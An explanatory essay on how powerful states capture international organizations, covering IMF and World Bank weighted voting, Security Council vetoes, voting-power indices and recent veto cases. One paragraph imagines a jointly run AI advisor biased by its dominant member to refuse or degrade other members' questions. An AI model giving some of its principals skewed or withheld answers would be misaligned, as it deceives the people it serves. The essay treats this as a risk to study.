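# Capture of international organizations by their most powerful members: evidence from vetoes and weighted voting

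## What capture means and how these institutions decide

States set up international organizations by treaty to act for all their members, for example by keeping the peace, lending to countries in financial trouble or checking that nuclear material is not used in weapons. But a few members often steer these organizations' decisions. Political scientists call it capture when one member does so repeatedly at the expense of the organization's purpose.

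In November 1990 Yemen, then a member of the UN Security Council, voted against the use of force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The United States then drastically reduced its aid to Yemen, as Sharp (2011) reports in *Yemen*, a briefing for the US Congress. A week before the vote, US Secretary of State James Baker had wanted Yemen's president to understand that $70 million a year was at risk, as Baker (1995) recounts in *Baker Twists Arms of Yemen, Colombia and Malaysia*, an excerpt from his memoirs.

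It is uncertain how much aid Yemen lost because of the vote itself. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) attributes the aid cut to the vote, while Sharp attributes it to Yemen's support for Iraq in general. The resolution did not depend on Yemen's vote. It needed nine votes and got twelve, with Cuba and Yemen against and China abstaining, according to the official voting record (United Nations, *Security Council resolution 678 (1990)*, 1990). A week earlier, the Los Angeles Times (1990) could count only seven members as ready to vote yes, which explains why Baker was travelling. The aid was American money that the United States was free to withhold. Pressure on a voter is one means of capturing an organization, but whether it amounts to capture depends on what the organization then does.

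### What counts as capture

Capture here means that a member repeatedly gets an organization to depart from its mandate or its ordinary standards in that member's favour. The term comes from the study of domestic regulation, where it usually refers to an industry capturing the agency that is supposed to supervise it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. They say that anyone who alleges it should first state what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could show the statement to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the special interest. They also require evidence that the special interest intended this shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to explain a good part of it.

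The definition needs one change to fit international organizations. An industry is outside its regulator, whereas a powerful state is a member of the organization, pays for it and has a legal right to help direct it. Self-interested influence is therefore normal, and identifying capture requires some other yardstick. The organization's mandate and the standards it applies to everyone else are a better yardstick than a general idea of the public interest, although mandates can be vague too. Vreeland (2019) uses much the same yardstick in his research review, *Corrupting International Organizations*, where he concludes that the main shareholders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have used it to fund governments for reasons outside its official purpose.

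Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulation, and weak when special interests have reduced its benefits without eliminating them. Most of the capture that researchers allege in international organizations looks weak, since the other members keep paying and taking part. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2024) write in *A Political Economy of International Organizations* that it is widely recognized that powerful states influence these bodies and even capture them "at times", but they also cite recent work that disputes this view.

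Much of what people call capture is influence that the members agreed to in the treaty. Any state that joins the IMF accepts that the United States will have more votes than any other member, so a US vote that settles a question under those rules is not in itself capture. The treaty gives the United States a larger part in applying the Fund's standards, but it does not exempt US allies from them. Influence becomes capture if the United States uses its votes, or others' knowledge that it has them, to win an ally easier terms than those standards would allow.

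Deadlock is a separate problem from capture. When one of the five states with a veto blocks a resolution, it stops the Security Council from acting but does not direct it to do anything else. Somebody may still benefit, because inaction has consequences. For instance, a peacekeeping mission may end, or sanctions may return. Who benefits from a deadlock often depends on this default outcome, so a state that can choose the default in advance has a good deal of power even if it never wins a vote.

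A decision can suit a powerful state and still be correct. The resolution on Iraq suited the United States very well, but Iraq had invaded its neighbour, and reversing an invasion is central to the Council's purpose. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's point that every public policy makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. A departure from ordinary procedure is better evidence of capture than a benefit to a powerful state. Yemen's ambassador to the UN, Abdallah al-Ashtal, alleged such a departure in an interview with Paul (1991), published as *Eventually There Can Only Be an Arab Solution*. He complained that the resolution rested on no identifiable article of the UN Charter and handed the fighting to troops outside the Council's command. But he was a diplomat on the losing side, and his complaint concerned a single decision.

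A practical test for capture asks whether the organization treated similar cases differently because of who was involved, and whether its treatment changed when the powerful state's interest changed. The second part matters because no two countries are exactly alike, so a sceptic can always find some innocent difference to explain why one borrower was favoured over another. Following one country over time removes many of those differences.

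Egypt's agreements with the IMF illustrate the test. Vreeland summarizes a study by the political scientist Bessma Momani, who compared four of them. In 1987 and 1991, the United States was anxious to keep Egypt stable and friendly, and the final terms reflected American preferences against the recommendations of the Fund's staff. In 1993 and 1996, Egypt was calmer and mattered less to Washington, and the board endorsed what the staff proposed. Egypt's economy also changed between agreements, so the timing alone would leave some doubt, but IMF staff described the American influence to Momani in interviews. Kuziemko and Werker found a similar pattern across developing countries, whose aid rose when they joined the Security Council and fell back soon after they left.

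The second part of the test can't be applied to a state whose interest never changes, and some decisions are so unusual that no similar case exists for comparison. The test suits the IMF and the World Bank, which make hundreds of comparable loans, much better than it suits the Security Council. Even a clear result shows only that treatment was unequal, not who caused it, so interviews and memoirs matter alongside the statistics.

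### Who sits and what they decide

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the other ten serve two-year terms. Regional groups nominate candidates for the elected seats, and the General Assembly, which includes all UN members, must approve them by a two-thirds majority. Elected members cannot seek immediate re-election. The Council can impose sanctions and authorize military action, and its decisions bind every UN member, including the great majority that had no vote on them. Article 24 of the Charter therefore describes the Council as acting on behalf of all members. A resolution passes with nine votes, provided that no permanent member vetoes it. An abstention does not count as a veto, so a resolution can pass when a permanent member abstains, as China did in 1990. The veto comes from a bargain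 made in 1945, when the large powers insisted on it.

The IMF and the World Bank both date from the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, and nearly every state belongs to both. The Fund lends to governments that are running out of money to pay what they owe abroad. Borrowers must change certain policies to receive the money, a requirement called conditionality. The World Bank finances development, from roads and farming to reforms of public finances. In each institution, a permanent staff under a single head, called the secretariat, prepares loans and a board of executive directors approves them. The Bank's board has 25 directors. The largest shareholders each have their own director, while smaller members share one. India's director, for example, also votes for Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka. The Fund's board has nearly the same make-up. Directors cast votes roughly in proportion to the money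 their countries have put in, which gives the United States about a sixth of the total in each institution. However, both boards try to reach agreement without a formal vote.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not secretly building weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all member states elects the other 22. Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority settles most questions, but the budget and the choice of Director General need two thirds. When inspectors report a problem, the Board judges whether the state has broken its commitments. The Board cannot punish states itself, so it can refer the hardest cases to the Security Council, where five states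 have a veto.

### Voting rules and the price of joining

Unanimity is the oldest rule. Every member must agree, so a majority cannot impose a decision on a state, and any state can block one. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, quotes a British delegate who said at the drafting of the League of Nations Covenant that international decisions "must by the nature of things be unanimous". Under majority voting, each state has one vote and the side with more votes wins. This is quick, but it can bind a state to a decision it opposed. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually according to how much money they have paid in. It dates back to at least the early nineteenth century, when the commission that governed shipping on the Rhine used it to choose its chief inspector. A veto lets a few members each block a decision alone, as every member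 can under unanimity.

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) collected the voting rules of 266 organizations. About 45 percent used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted votes, according to the summary in *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. In practice, organizations mix these rules. Many require a special majority, a threshold above one half, for their most important decisions, and a high enough threshold gives a member with a large block of votes a veto. The IMF requires 85 percent of the vote to change its members' contributions, so the United States can block such a change alone.

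Formal voting rules matter even when members decide by consensus. Zamora calls consensus a kind of informal unanimity, in which a single dissenter can force a formal vote. Members know who would win that vote, so a small state at the IMF that holds out against the large shareholders can expect to lose, and it bargains with that in mind.

Powerful states demand extra votes before they join because they have less need to join. A rich country can lend its own money and a strong one can send its own army, so each has little reason to hand these resources to a body where smaller states could decide how to use them. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes an argument that recurs whenever states design such a body, in which the rich ask for power in proportion to what they pay and the poor appeal to the equality of sovereign states. When rich states lose this argument,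 they tend to stay out or make sure the body cannot bind them. The UN General Assembly gives every state one vote, and most of its resolutions are only recommendations. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor, did not adopt weighted voting, and Forethought gives this as the reason the United States never joined.

Weaker states ask for protection in return. At Bretton Woods, they feared that weighted voting would leave them exposed to later policy changes, according to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, which describes the right to withdraw as one safeguard. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans tested this idea on organizations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. However,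 the right to withdraw gives less protection to a country that urgently needs a loan.

Ordinary members also have a reason to want the dominant member, the state with the most power in an organization, to have a large share of the votes. Malis and colleagues built a mathematical model of a development bank in which the dominant member cares only about a project's political value, the other contributors care only about development, and the secretariat wants only to get projects approved. The secretariat recommends some poor projects that the dominant member likes and some good ones that bring that member nothing. The other contributors accept the poor projects because the bank gives them access to the dominant member's money and to expert advice on what works. If the dominant member has too few votes, the secretariat becomes reluctant to propose projects, and if it has too many, the secretariat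 can neglect everyone else. The assumed motives are deliberately extreme. The model shows that some favouritism can be part of a bargain that all sides prefer to no bargain, but not how much favouritism the World Bank's members actually tolerate for that reason.

Such bargains have a downside for borrowers. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a working paper on how international bodies raise and spend money, concludes that where larger contributions bring more votes, large economies can steer resources towards the partners they prefer. It finds no sign of this in more equal institutions such as the UN. The difference is probably less sharp than that, because Kuziemko and Werker found that UNICEF, the UN's children's fund, also gave more to countries while they sat on the Security Council. They note that the United States has long had great control over UNICEF.

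### The shared advisor

Suppose that several states jointly controlled an AI that answered questions better than any human expert, on anything from vaccine design to military strategy. Call it a shared advisor, and call whoever runs its computers, training, access and logs the operator. No such body exists, but Forethought compiled its survey of voting rules for a series of papers on whether governments should develop advanced AI together, and the problem of control is familiar. The members would have pooled something valuable on the understanding that it served them all, and a state that supplied most of the chips or the money would expect more say. It might use that position to get fuller answers than the others, to have their questions refused, or to bias the advice they received. The same test would apply, which is whether two members who ask the same question get equally good answers,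 and whether the answers change when the dominant member's interest does. Comparing answers would be harder than comparing IMF loans, because members would want to keep their questions secret and might be unable to judge advice from a system that knew more than their own experts. In the model by Malis and colleagues, as the secretariat's expertise grows, the other members follow its recommendations more often and the dominant member's votes are worth less to it, until at some point it prefers to leave. If that logic carries over, a very good and impartial advisor would give its most powerful member a reason either to bias it or to build its own.

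## Measuring how much power a vote gives

A member's share of the votes can differ widely from its share of the power to decide. Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The member with 50 votes can win with either of the others, but those two cannot win together because they have only 50 votes between them. The member with 1 vote therefore has the same power as the member with 49, since each can pass a proposal with the largest member's support but not without it.

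Before 1973, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, but Leech (2002) points out in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* that this vote could never change the outcome. The other five members had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, and a decision needed 12. Luxembourg's vote could change the outcome only if the other members in favor had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

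A small member can also lose its power when it gains votes. O'Neill and Peleg give the example of five members with 12, 16, 16, 16 and 40 votes, where 51 are enough to pass a motion. The smallest and largest members can pass a motion together. If the organization tries to help small members by dividing a quarter of the votes equally among all five, the totals become 14, 17, 17, 17 and 35. The smallest member has gained two votes, but its vote can no longer change the result, because the three middle members can now win without it and it can no longer pass a motion with only the largest member. O'Neill and Peleg add that such cases are unlikely in large organizations, where so many combinations are possible that a small member's vote will nearly always matter in some of them.

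### Two ways of counting

A voting power index measures how often a member's vote would decide the outcome, counted over all possible line-ups. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced the best-known one in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They worried that a voting system could have a bias that its designers neither intended nor noticed.

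The Shapley-Shubik index is based on the orders in which members could join the supporters of a proposal one at a time. In each order, the decisive member is the one that turns a losing group into a winning one by joining. A member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is decisive. Three members can join in six orders. In the example with 50, 49 and 1 votes, the largest member is decisive whenever it joins second or third, which happens in four of the six. Each of the others is decisive once, when it joins second, after the largest member. The index is therefore 67 percent for the largest member and 17 percent for each of the others.

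For *n* members, the index of member *i* is

φ(i) = Σ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every group of other members that loses without member *i* and wins with it, and *s* is the number of members in the group, not counting *i*. The factorials give the number of orders in which those *s* members come before *i* and the rest come after.

The Banzhaf index leaves out the order of joining. It takes each combination of yes and no votes that the other members could cast and asks whether member *i*'s vote would change the result. If η(i) is the number of combinations in which it would, then

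β′(i) = η(i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

is the chance that member *i* is decisive when all the others vote by tossing a coin. Dividing η(i) by the total for all members gives *i*'s share of the power, which is the figure that researchers usually report. In the three-member example the counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the shares are 60, 20 and 20 percent. The index bears the name of the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965, but Leech credits Lionel Penrose with inventing it in 1946.

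The choice between the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices depends partly on what the members are voting about. The Shapley-Shubik index is based on a theory of how players divide a prize. The sociologist James Coleman objected that most votes lead to an action with fixed consequences for everybody, so there is no prize to divide. He therefore counted each combination of members once, regardless of order, in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman 1968). Leech also prefers the Banzhaf index, partly because it better fitted independent evidence about company shareholders.

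### The Security Council worked through

A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. If we ignore abstention for now, every permanent member must vote yes for a resolution to pass. An elected member then changes the outcome only if it is the ninth to join those in favor, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected members.

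There are C(9,3) = 84 ways to choose those three. The eight earlier members can come in 8! orders and the six later ones in 6!, out of 15! orders for the whole Council:

84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.00186

An elected member's index is thus about 0.19 percent. The ten elected members have 1.9 percent between them, and the permanent members share the remaining 98.1 percent, or 19.6 percent each. By this measure, one permanent member has as much power as 105 elected ones. These index values match those in *Power and Satisfaction in the United Nations Security Council* (O'Neill 1996).

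The gap is narrower on the Banzhaf index, at about ten to one. Of the 32,768 possible combinations of yes and no votes, 848 pass a resolution. A permanent member is decisive in all 848 and an elected member in 84. *Squaring the circle?* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) reports the resulting shares as 16.7 percent for each permanent member and 1.65 percent for each elected one.

The two indices differ so much because they weigh near-unanimous support differently. A given permanent member comes last in one out of fifteen voting orders and is always decisive there, since the other fourteen members can pass nothing without it. This adds 6.7 percentage points to its Shapley-Shubik index. In the Banzhaf count, unanimous support from the other fourteen is just one of the 16,384 ways they can vote. When the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965 and the minimum rose from seven votes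 to nine, an elected seat's Banzhaf share rose slightly, from 1.59 to 1.65 percent, but its Shapley-Shubik index fell from 0.22 to 0.19 percent. The indices support the conclusion that permanent members have far more formal power, but not an exact ratio.

Coleman focused more on how rarely the Security Council as a whole could act. He found it "nearly immobilized originally" and even less able to act after it grew. Hosli and colleagues calculated that 2.78 percent of the possible combinations of members could pass a resolution before 1965, and 2.59 percent since.

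### What the threshold does

A member that can reach a majority threshold alone has all the power. If the largest member in the opening example had 51 votes instead of 50, its index would rise from 67 to 100 percent, and the other two would have no power. Likewise, a state with 52 percent of the votes in a joint AI project would control every decision the project made by simple majority.

Raising the threshold generally makes it harder for members to pass a decision and easier for them to block one. Coleman measured these two powers separately. A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning combinations of members that would fail without it, and its power to initiate action is the share of losing combinations that would win if it joined. Leech calculated both for the IMF's Board of Governors, on which every member country sits, using 1999 votes. The United States then had 17.55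 percent of the votes and Japan, the next largest member, had 6.30 percent.

| Votes needed to pass | Combinations that can pass a decision | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent | Japan's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% | 17% | 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% | 41% | 12% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 99.99% | 3.3% | 79% | 2.6% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% | 0.001% |

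Even without a veto, the United States could have blocked about three quarters of the decisions that would otherwise have passed by simple majority. An 85 percent threshold lets it block every decision, but leaves it almost no power to get its own proposals through. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, had warned of this in 1943, when the Americans wanted a four-fifths majority for the largest decisions. He told them it would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them.

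The pattern has exceptions in small bodies. When three members have 1, 3 and 3 votes, they are equally powerful if a motion needs four votes to pass. If it needs five or six, the smallest member's vote never affects the outcome. If it needs seven, the smallest member has a veto.

Leech also calculated each member's share of power. At a simple majority, the United States had 25.4 percent of the power with 17.55 percent of the votes, and every other member had a slightly smaller share of power than of votes. The Fund would have had to cut the American share of votes to about 14 percent to bring its share of power down to 17.55 percent. At the 85 percent threshold, the American share of power fell to 3.573 percent, against Japan's 3.565 percent, and the United States would have needed almost 70 percent of the votes to keep 17.55 percent of the power. In *Optimising the decision threshold in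 a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) finds that the imbalance persists, with the United States holding 23.3 percent of the power at a simple majority on 16.5 percent of the votes. She finds that power would match votes most closely at a threshold of 58 to 60 percent.

Leech concludes that the United States should give up its veto and support simple majority voting, because that rule maximizes both US influence and the Fund's ability to act. This follows only if the United States wants the Fund to do new things. A state that is content with the default outcome loses little when an organization cannot act, and it may value a guaranteed veto more than a good chance of winning votes.

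### Testing the indices

The 85 percent result also shows how little the indices can predict. If governments voted by tossing coins, about one proposal in 80,000 would pass. Yet Petróczy notes that in December 2023 the Fund completed a revision of its members' contributions, which requires 85 percent. Governments negotiate first and seldom put a proposal to the vote if they expect it to fail. Hosli and colleagues call the assumption that members vote independently "implausibly strong", but defend it for judging a voting rule on its own, before anyone knows which issues will come up or how members will divide over them.

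They also tested how much the assumption matters for the Council by giving the permanent members' votes the same correlations they had in the General Assembly from 1946 to 2002. The results hardly changed. The United States, Britain and France tended to vote together and against Russia and China, so the agreements and disagreements largely offset one another. But they still treated the elected members as independent, although many of these have a patron or ally among the permanent five.

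O'Neill also calculated a version of the Shapley-Shubik index that accounts for likely alliances, using General Assembly votes from after the Soviet Union broke up. He found that permanent members with unusual positions, such as China, were especially powerful. This is probably because a state far from the others is usually the last to agree, and if it has a veto, nothing can pass until it does. States without a veto still had almost no power.

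In a debate about the European Union, the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis criticized power indices more generally, arguing that a measure that ignores what governments want cannot explain what they do. Leech replies that the indices are tools for designing institutions, not models of behaviour. That is a fair defence, but it limits what the indices can show about capture. A large index shows that a member has the means to steer decisions, but it does not show whether the member has used them to obtain a departure from the organization's standards.

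The rarity of formal votes is a weaker objection to power indices, since members who seek consensus still bargain with the likely result of a vote in mind. However, Lockwood Payton (2010) argues in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* that states in the voting minority push for consensus whether or not they are major powers. Consensus may therefore give weaker states more influence than their index suggests.

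The indices also don't measure power over the agenda. A permanent member can keep a proposal from reaching a vote by threatening a veto in private. Elected members have some of this power too, because the Council presidency rotates among all fifteen members and gives its holder some control over the agenda and the order of votes on amendments.

Kuziemko and Werker found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 percent on average while it served on the Security Council. This is hard to reconcile with the index, which gives an elected member less than 0.2 percent of the power, so little that the member seems hardly worth paying. Kuziemko and Werker themselves list this among the reasons to doubt that such countries would receive more aid. Either the United States was wasting its money or it valued something that the index doesn't measure.

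The five permanent members cannot pass a resolution alone. They need at least four elected members, and any seven elected members can block a resolution by withholding their votes. The index already accounts for this nine-vote minimum, so the rule alone cannot explain the payments. The timing of the payments matters more. The index averages over every possible division of the Council, including those in which a permanent member is opposed and the elected members' votes cannot change the outcome. A government that wants a resolution would normally wait to pay until it expected no veto. If all five permanent members are in favour, the resolution passes if at least four of the ten elected members join them. Each elected member then has a tenth of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, about fifty times its usual share. If the other nine elected members vote by tossing coins, its chance of being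 decisive is 84 in 512, or 16 percent.

When a permanent member abstains, one more elected member must vote in favor for a resolution to pass. When China abstained on Iraq in 1990, the other four permanent members needed five elected votes instead of four, and they got eight.

The last three of those votes were worth nothing by the logic of the index, since a resolution with nine votes is as binding as one with twelve. Vreeland and Dreher (2014), in *The Political Economy of the United Nations Security Council*, argue that governments are mainly buying legitimacy. A government about to go to war wants the Council's approval to persuade others that the war is justified, and approval from many countries is more persuasive than a bare minimum. That would make a vote worth paying for even when the resolution is certain to pass without it.

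## The Security Council veto

A permanent member's vote against a draft resolution counts as a veto only if the draft has the nine votes it needs to pass. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, such as sending a question to the General Assembly. On 30 October 2026, the Security Council voted on two rival drafts about Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975, and both failed. The American draft won eleven votes, so Russia's vote against it was a veto. The Russian draft won three votes, while eleven members abstained and the United States voted against it. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, notes that the United States did not need its veto because the Russian draft was six votes short.

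### The record

From 1946 to the end of 2025, the permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the organization Security Council Report. Vetoes outnumber drafts because two or three members sometimes veto the same one. The national totals add up to only 318 because two vetoes blocked candidates for Secretary-General in private meetings, and no official record names the states that cast them.

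| Permanent member | Vetoes to the end of 2025 | Of these, against states applying to join the UN | Vetoes from 1990 to 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 155 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 21 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A third of the Soviet and Russian vetoes blocked countries from joining the UN, sometimes the same country several times, when Moscow thought the West was unfairly excluding the socialist states of Eastern Europe. Without those vetoes, Russia's lead over the United States shrinks to 104 against 87. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) provides the membership figures, and *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) provides the figures since 1990.

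Veto totals also depend on who was in the minority. In the UN's first two decades, most members leaned towards the West, so the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did. Decolonization then brought in many states that disagreed with the United States, which cast its first veto in 1970 and has used the veto more than any other member since.

Most American vetoes have protected Israel. Russia has vetoed eighteen draft resolutions on Syria since the civil war there began in 2011, and China joined it on ten of them. Between 1974 and 1981, the United States, Britain and France jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. All three had strong economic ties with South Africa. Britain and France cast their last vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft that condemned the American invasion of Panama.

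Vetoes have become more common again. Permanent members vetoed 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years. In 2026, Russia and China vetoed a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 April and another on monitoring the sanctions against Iran on 17 September. Russia alone later vetoed the Western Sahara draft. Each of the three drafts received eleven votes in favour. These vetoes bring Russia's total to at least 158 and China's to at least 23.

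### Blocking, shielding and threatening

The Hormuz veto stopped the Council from acting. Bahrain and five other Arab states had proposed a resolution demanding an end to Iranian attacks on shipping and encouraging states to coordinate naval escorts. Russia's ambassador objected that the draft presented Iran as the only source of tension and left out the American and Israeli attacks on the country, according to UN News' *Russia and China veto resolution on Strait of Hormuz*. China's ambassador also said it ignored the causes of the conflict. The objection has some substance, but a state that merely wanted to protect Iran could have made it too, so the vote alone isn't enough to establish the motive.

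A permanent member's motive is clearer when it vetoes criticism of its own conduct. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. That September, it vetoed one condemning the referendums it had organized on Ukrainian territory.

A threatened veto can have the same effect as a cast one without appearing in the statistics. States usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass. If a permanent member says privately that it will vote no, the sponsors may weaken the text or drop it. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases where such threats, explicit or implied, prevented meaningful action against mass atrocities. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the Council for authorization, because NATO members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it.

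Few vetoes can mean either that the permanent members agree or that sponsors don't put drafts to a vote when they expect a veto. The 1990s had ten vetoed drafts, the fewest of any decade. Relations among the permanent members were unusually good, but the Rwandan genocide also happened in that decade. Security Council Report suggests that a university or think tank should systematically record veto threats, noting which member made each one, how, and what the draft said. Even then, a diplomat may report a threat that the member in question denies making.

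### Appointments and amendments

The veto also covers the choice of the UN's Secretary-General. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation, and the Assembly has never rejected the Council's nominee. Council members first hold informal polls in which they mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". A permanent member's "discourage" usually ends a candidacy, since it signals a veto in the formal vote. In 1996, the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, and Kofi Annan became Secretary-General as a late compromise.

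António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and ten Security Council straw polls have failed to produce a successor. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth, on 30 November, with eleven "encourage" votes and four "discourage" votes, two of the latter from permanent members, according to the leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). No other candidate received more than eight "encourage" votes. The Lowy Institute's early December commentary, *Asking “who will be the next UN Secretary-General” is the wrong question*, says the two permanent members were probably the United States and Russia, and reports that at least one permanent member objects to each of the three front-runners.

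A candidate for Secretary-General needs the approval of all five permanent members, and so has good reason not to offend any of them. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana drew many "discourage" votes after she described Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide, and the Lowy Institute argues that a reformer who promised to curb the veto would threaten all five. But the five show no sign of wanting the same kind of Secretary-General, and the commentary attributes the deadlock to their five different ideas of the job.

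The Charter has no procedure for a vacancy in the office of Secretary-General. In 1950, after the Soviet Union vetoed a new term for Trygve Lie, the General Assembly extended his existing term, and the Soviet Union called the extension illegal. The United States has reportedly ruled out an extension for Guterres. If the deadline passes without an appointment, his deputy might run the secretariat without the powers that the Charter gives a Secretary-General, so a permanent member that wants a less active UN would lose little by waiting.

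A permanent member can also block any amendment to the Charter, including one that would limit the veto, by not ratifying it. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent ones. The amendment that enlarged the Council in 1965 met these requirements, but it did not change the veto.

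### What happens when nothing passes

A veto of a new mission or new sanctions leaves things as they were. But many bodies the Council creates have a time limit, so a permanent member can end one by vetoing its renewal.

The UN mission in Western Sahara had monitored a ceasefire since 1991 and was supposed to organize a referendum on the territory's future, which never took place. Its mandate ran out on 31 October 2026, and the mission would close if the Security Council passed neither of two drafts. The American draft would have ended peacekeeping the following April and declared autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty "the only feasible solution". Russia's draft would have extended the existing mandate for a year.

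The votes suggest that Russia preferred closing the mission to accepting the American text, and the United States seems to have preferred closure to a plain extension, so the mission closed. If the mandate had continued until the Council voted to end it, Russia could have kept the old mission with a single veto. Russia's veto did prevent the Council from endorsing Morocco's claim, and the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for the territory, thanked Russia for it. But Morocco also celebrated the end of the mission, which its royal cabinet called "a major development", according to allAfrica's *Morocco Lauds End of 35-Year Minurso Mission in Sahara* (2026).

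Russia's ambassador blamed the mission's end on the states that had not supported his draft. This is partly fair, since the draft would have had the nine votes it needed if six of the eleven abstaining members had supported it. But the United States could then have vetoed it, and the abstaining states may have seen no point in forcing it to. The record can't show whether this was their reason, because an expected veto is as hard to document as a threatened one.

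Time limits are especially useful to a state that a UN body is investigating. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), a newsletter article highly critical of both governments, points out that the panel had reported Russian breaches of those sanctions. The sanctions had no expiry date and stayed in force, but the Council lost its independent source of information about who was breaking them.

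### The snapback clause

In 2015 the Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed an agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and provided for lifting earlier UN sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The resolution's "snapback" clause therefore reversed the usual default. Any state in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, and the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone, even if Russia and China objected.

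France, Britain and Germany used the clause in August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. The draft needed nine votes to pass, so the Western powers did not need their vetoes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months also got four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

Russia and China rejected the three governments' notification as invalid. China blames the dispute on the United States, which withdrew from the nuclear agreement in 2018 and later attacked Iran. Russia also argued in the Council that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry took the whole subject off the agenda (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

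These objections could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they weakened the monitoring that followed. The clause had also revived a panel of experts to report violations. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council had to approve the experts by consensus and failed to do so for a year. Unlike the sanctions, the panel's mandate needed renewal, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal on 17 September 2026. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Council that same month.

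Snapback thus shows that a default chosen in advance can defeat a veto if the outcome needs no further decision. Appointing experts and renewing their mandate did need decisions, so the objecting powers regained their influence there. The clause also favored Iran's accusers by giving them the power to decide alone, which Iran's protectors had previously held. It existed only because Russia and China had accepted it in 2015 as part of a deal they wanted.

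### Attempts to restrain the veto

The oldest remedy is Uniting for Peace, a procedure the General Assembly created in 1950 to bypass the Council's deadlock over the Korean War. If a veto stops the Council from acting, nine Council members or a majority of the Assembly can call an emergency session. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including the use of force, by a two-thirds vote. It has recommended force only once, for Korea in 1951. The Council has referred eight questions to the Assembly this way, most recently Ukraine in 2022.

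The sessions have produced some results. In November 2022, the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe set one up six months later. In 2016, acting outside the procedure, the Assembly created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, which Russia had repeatedly shielded in the Council. But its resolutions do not bind states. The Assembly demanded a permanent ceasefire in Gaza in December 2024, and the United States was still vetoing draft resolutions on the war in September 2025. The Assembly has been most effective at tasks that willing states can carry out without the cooperation of the state the veto protected.

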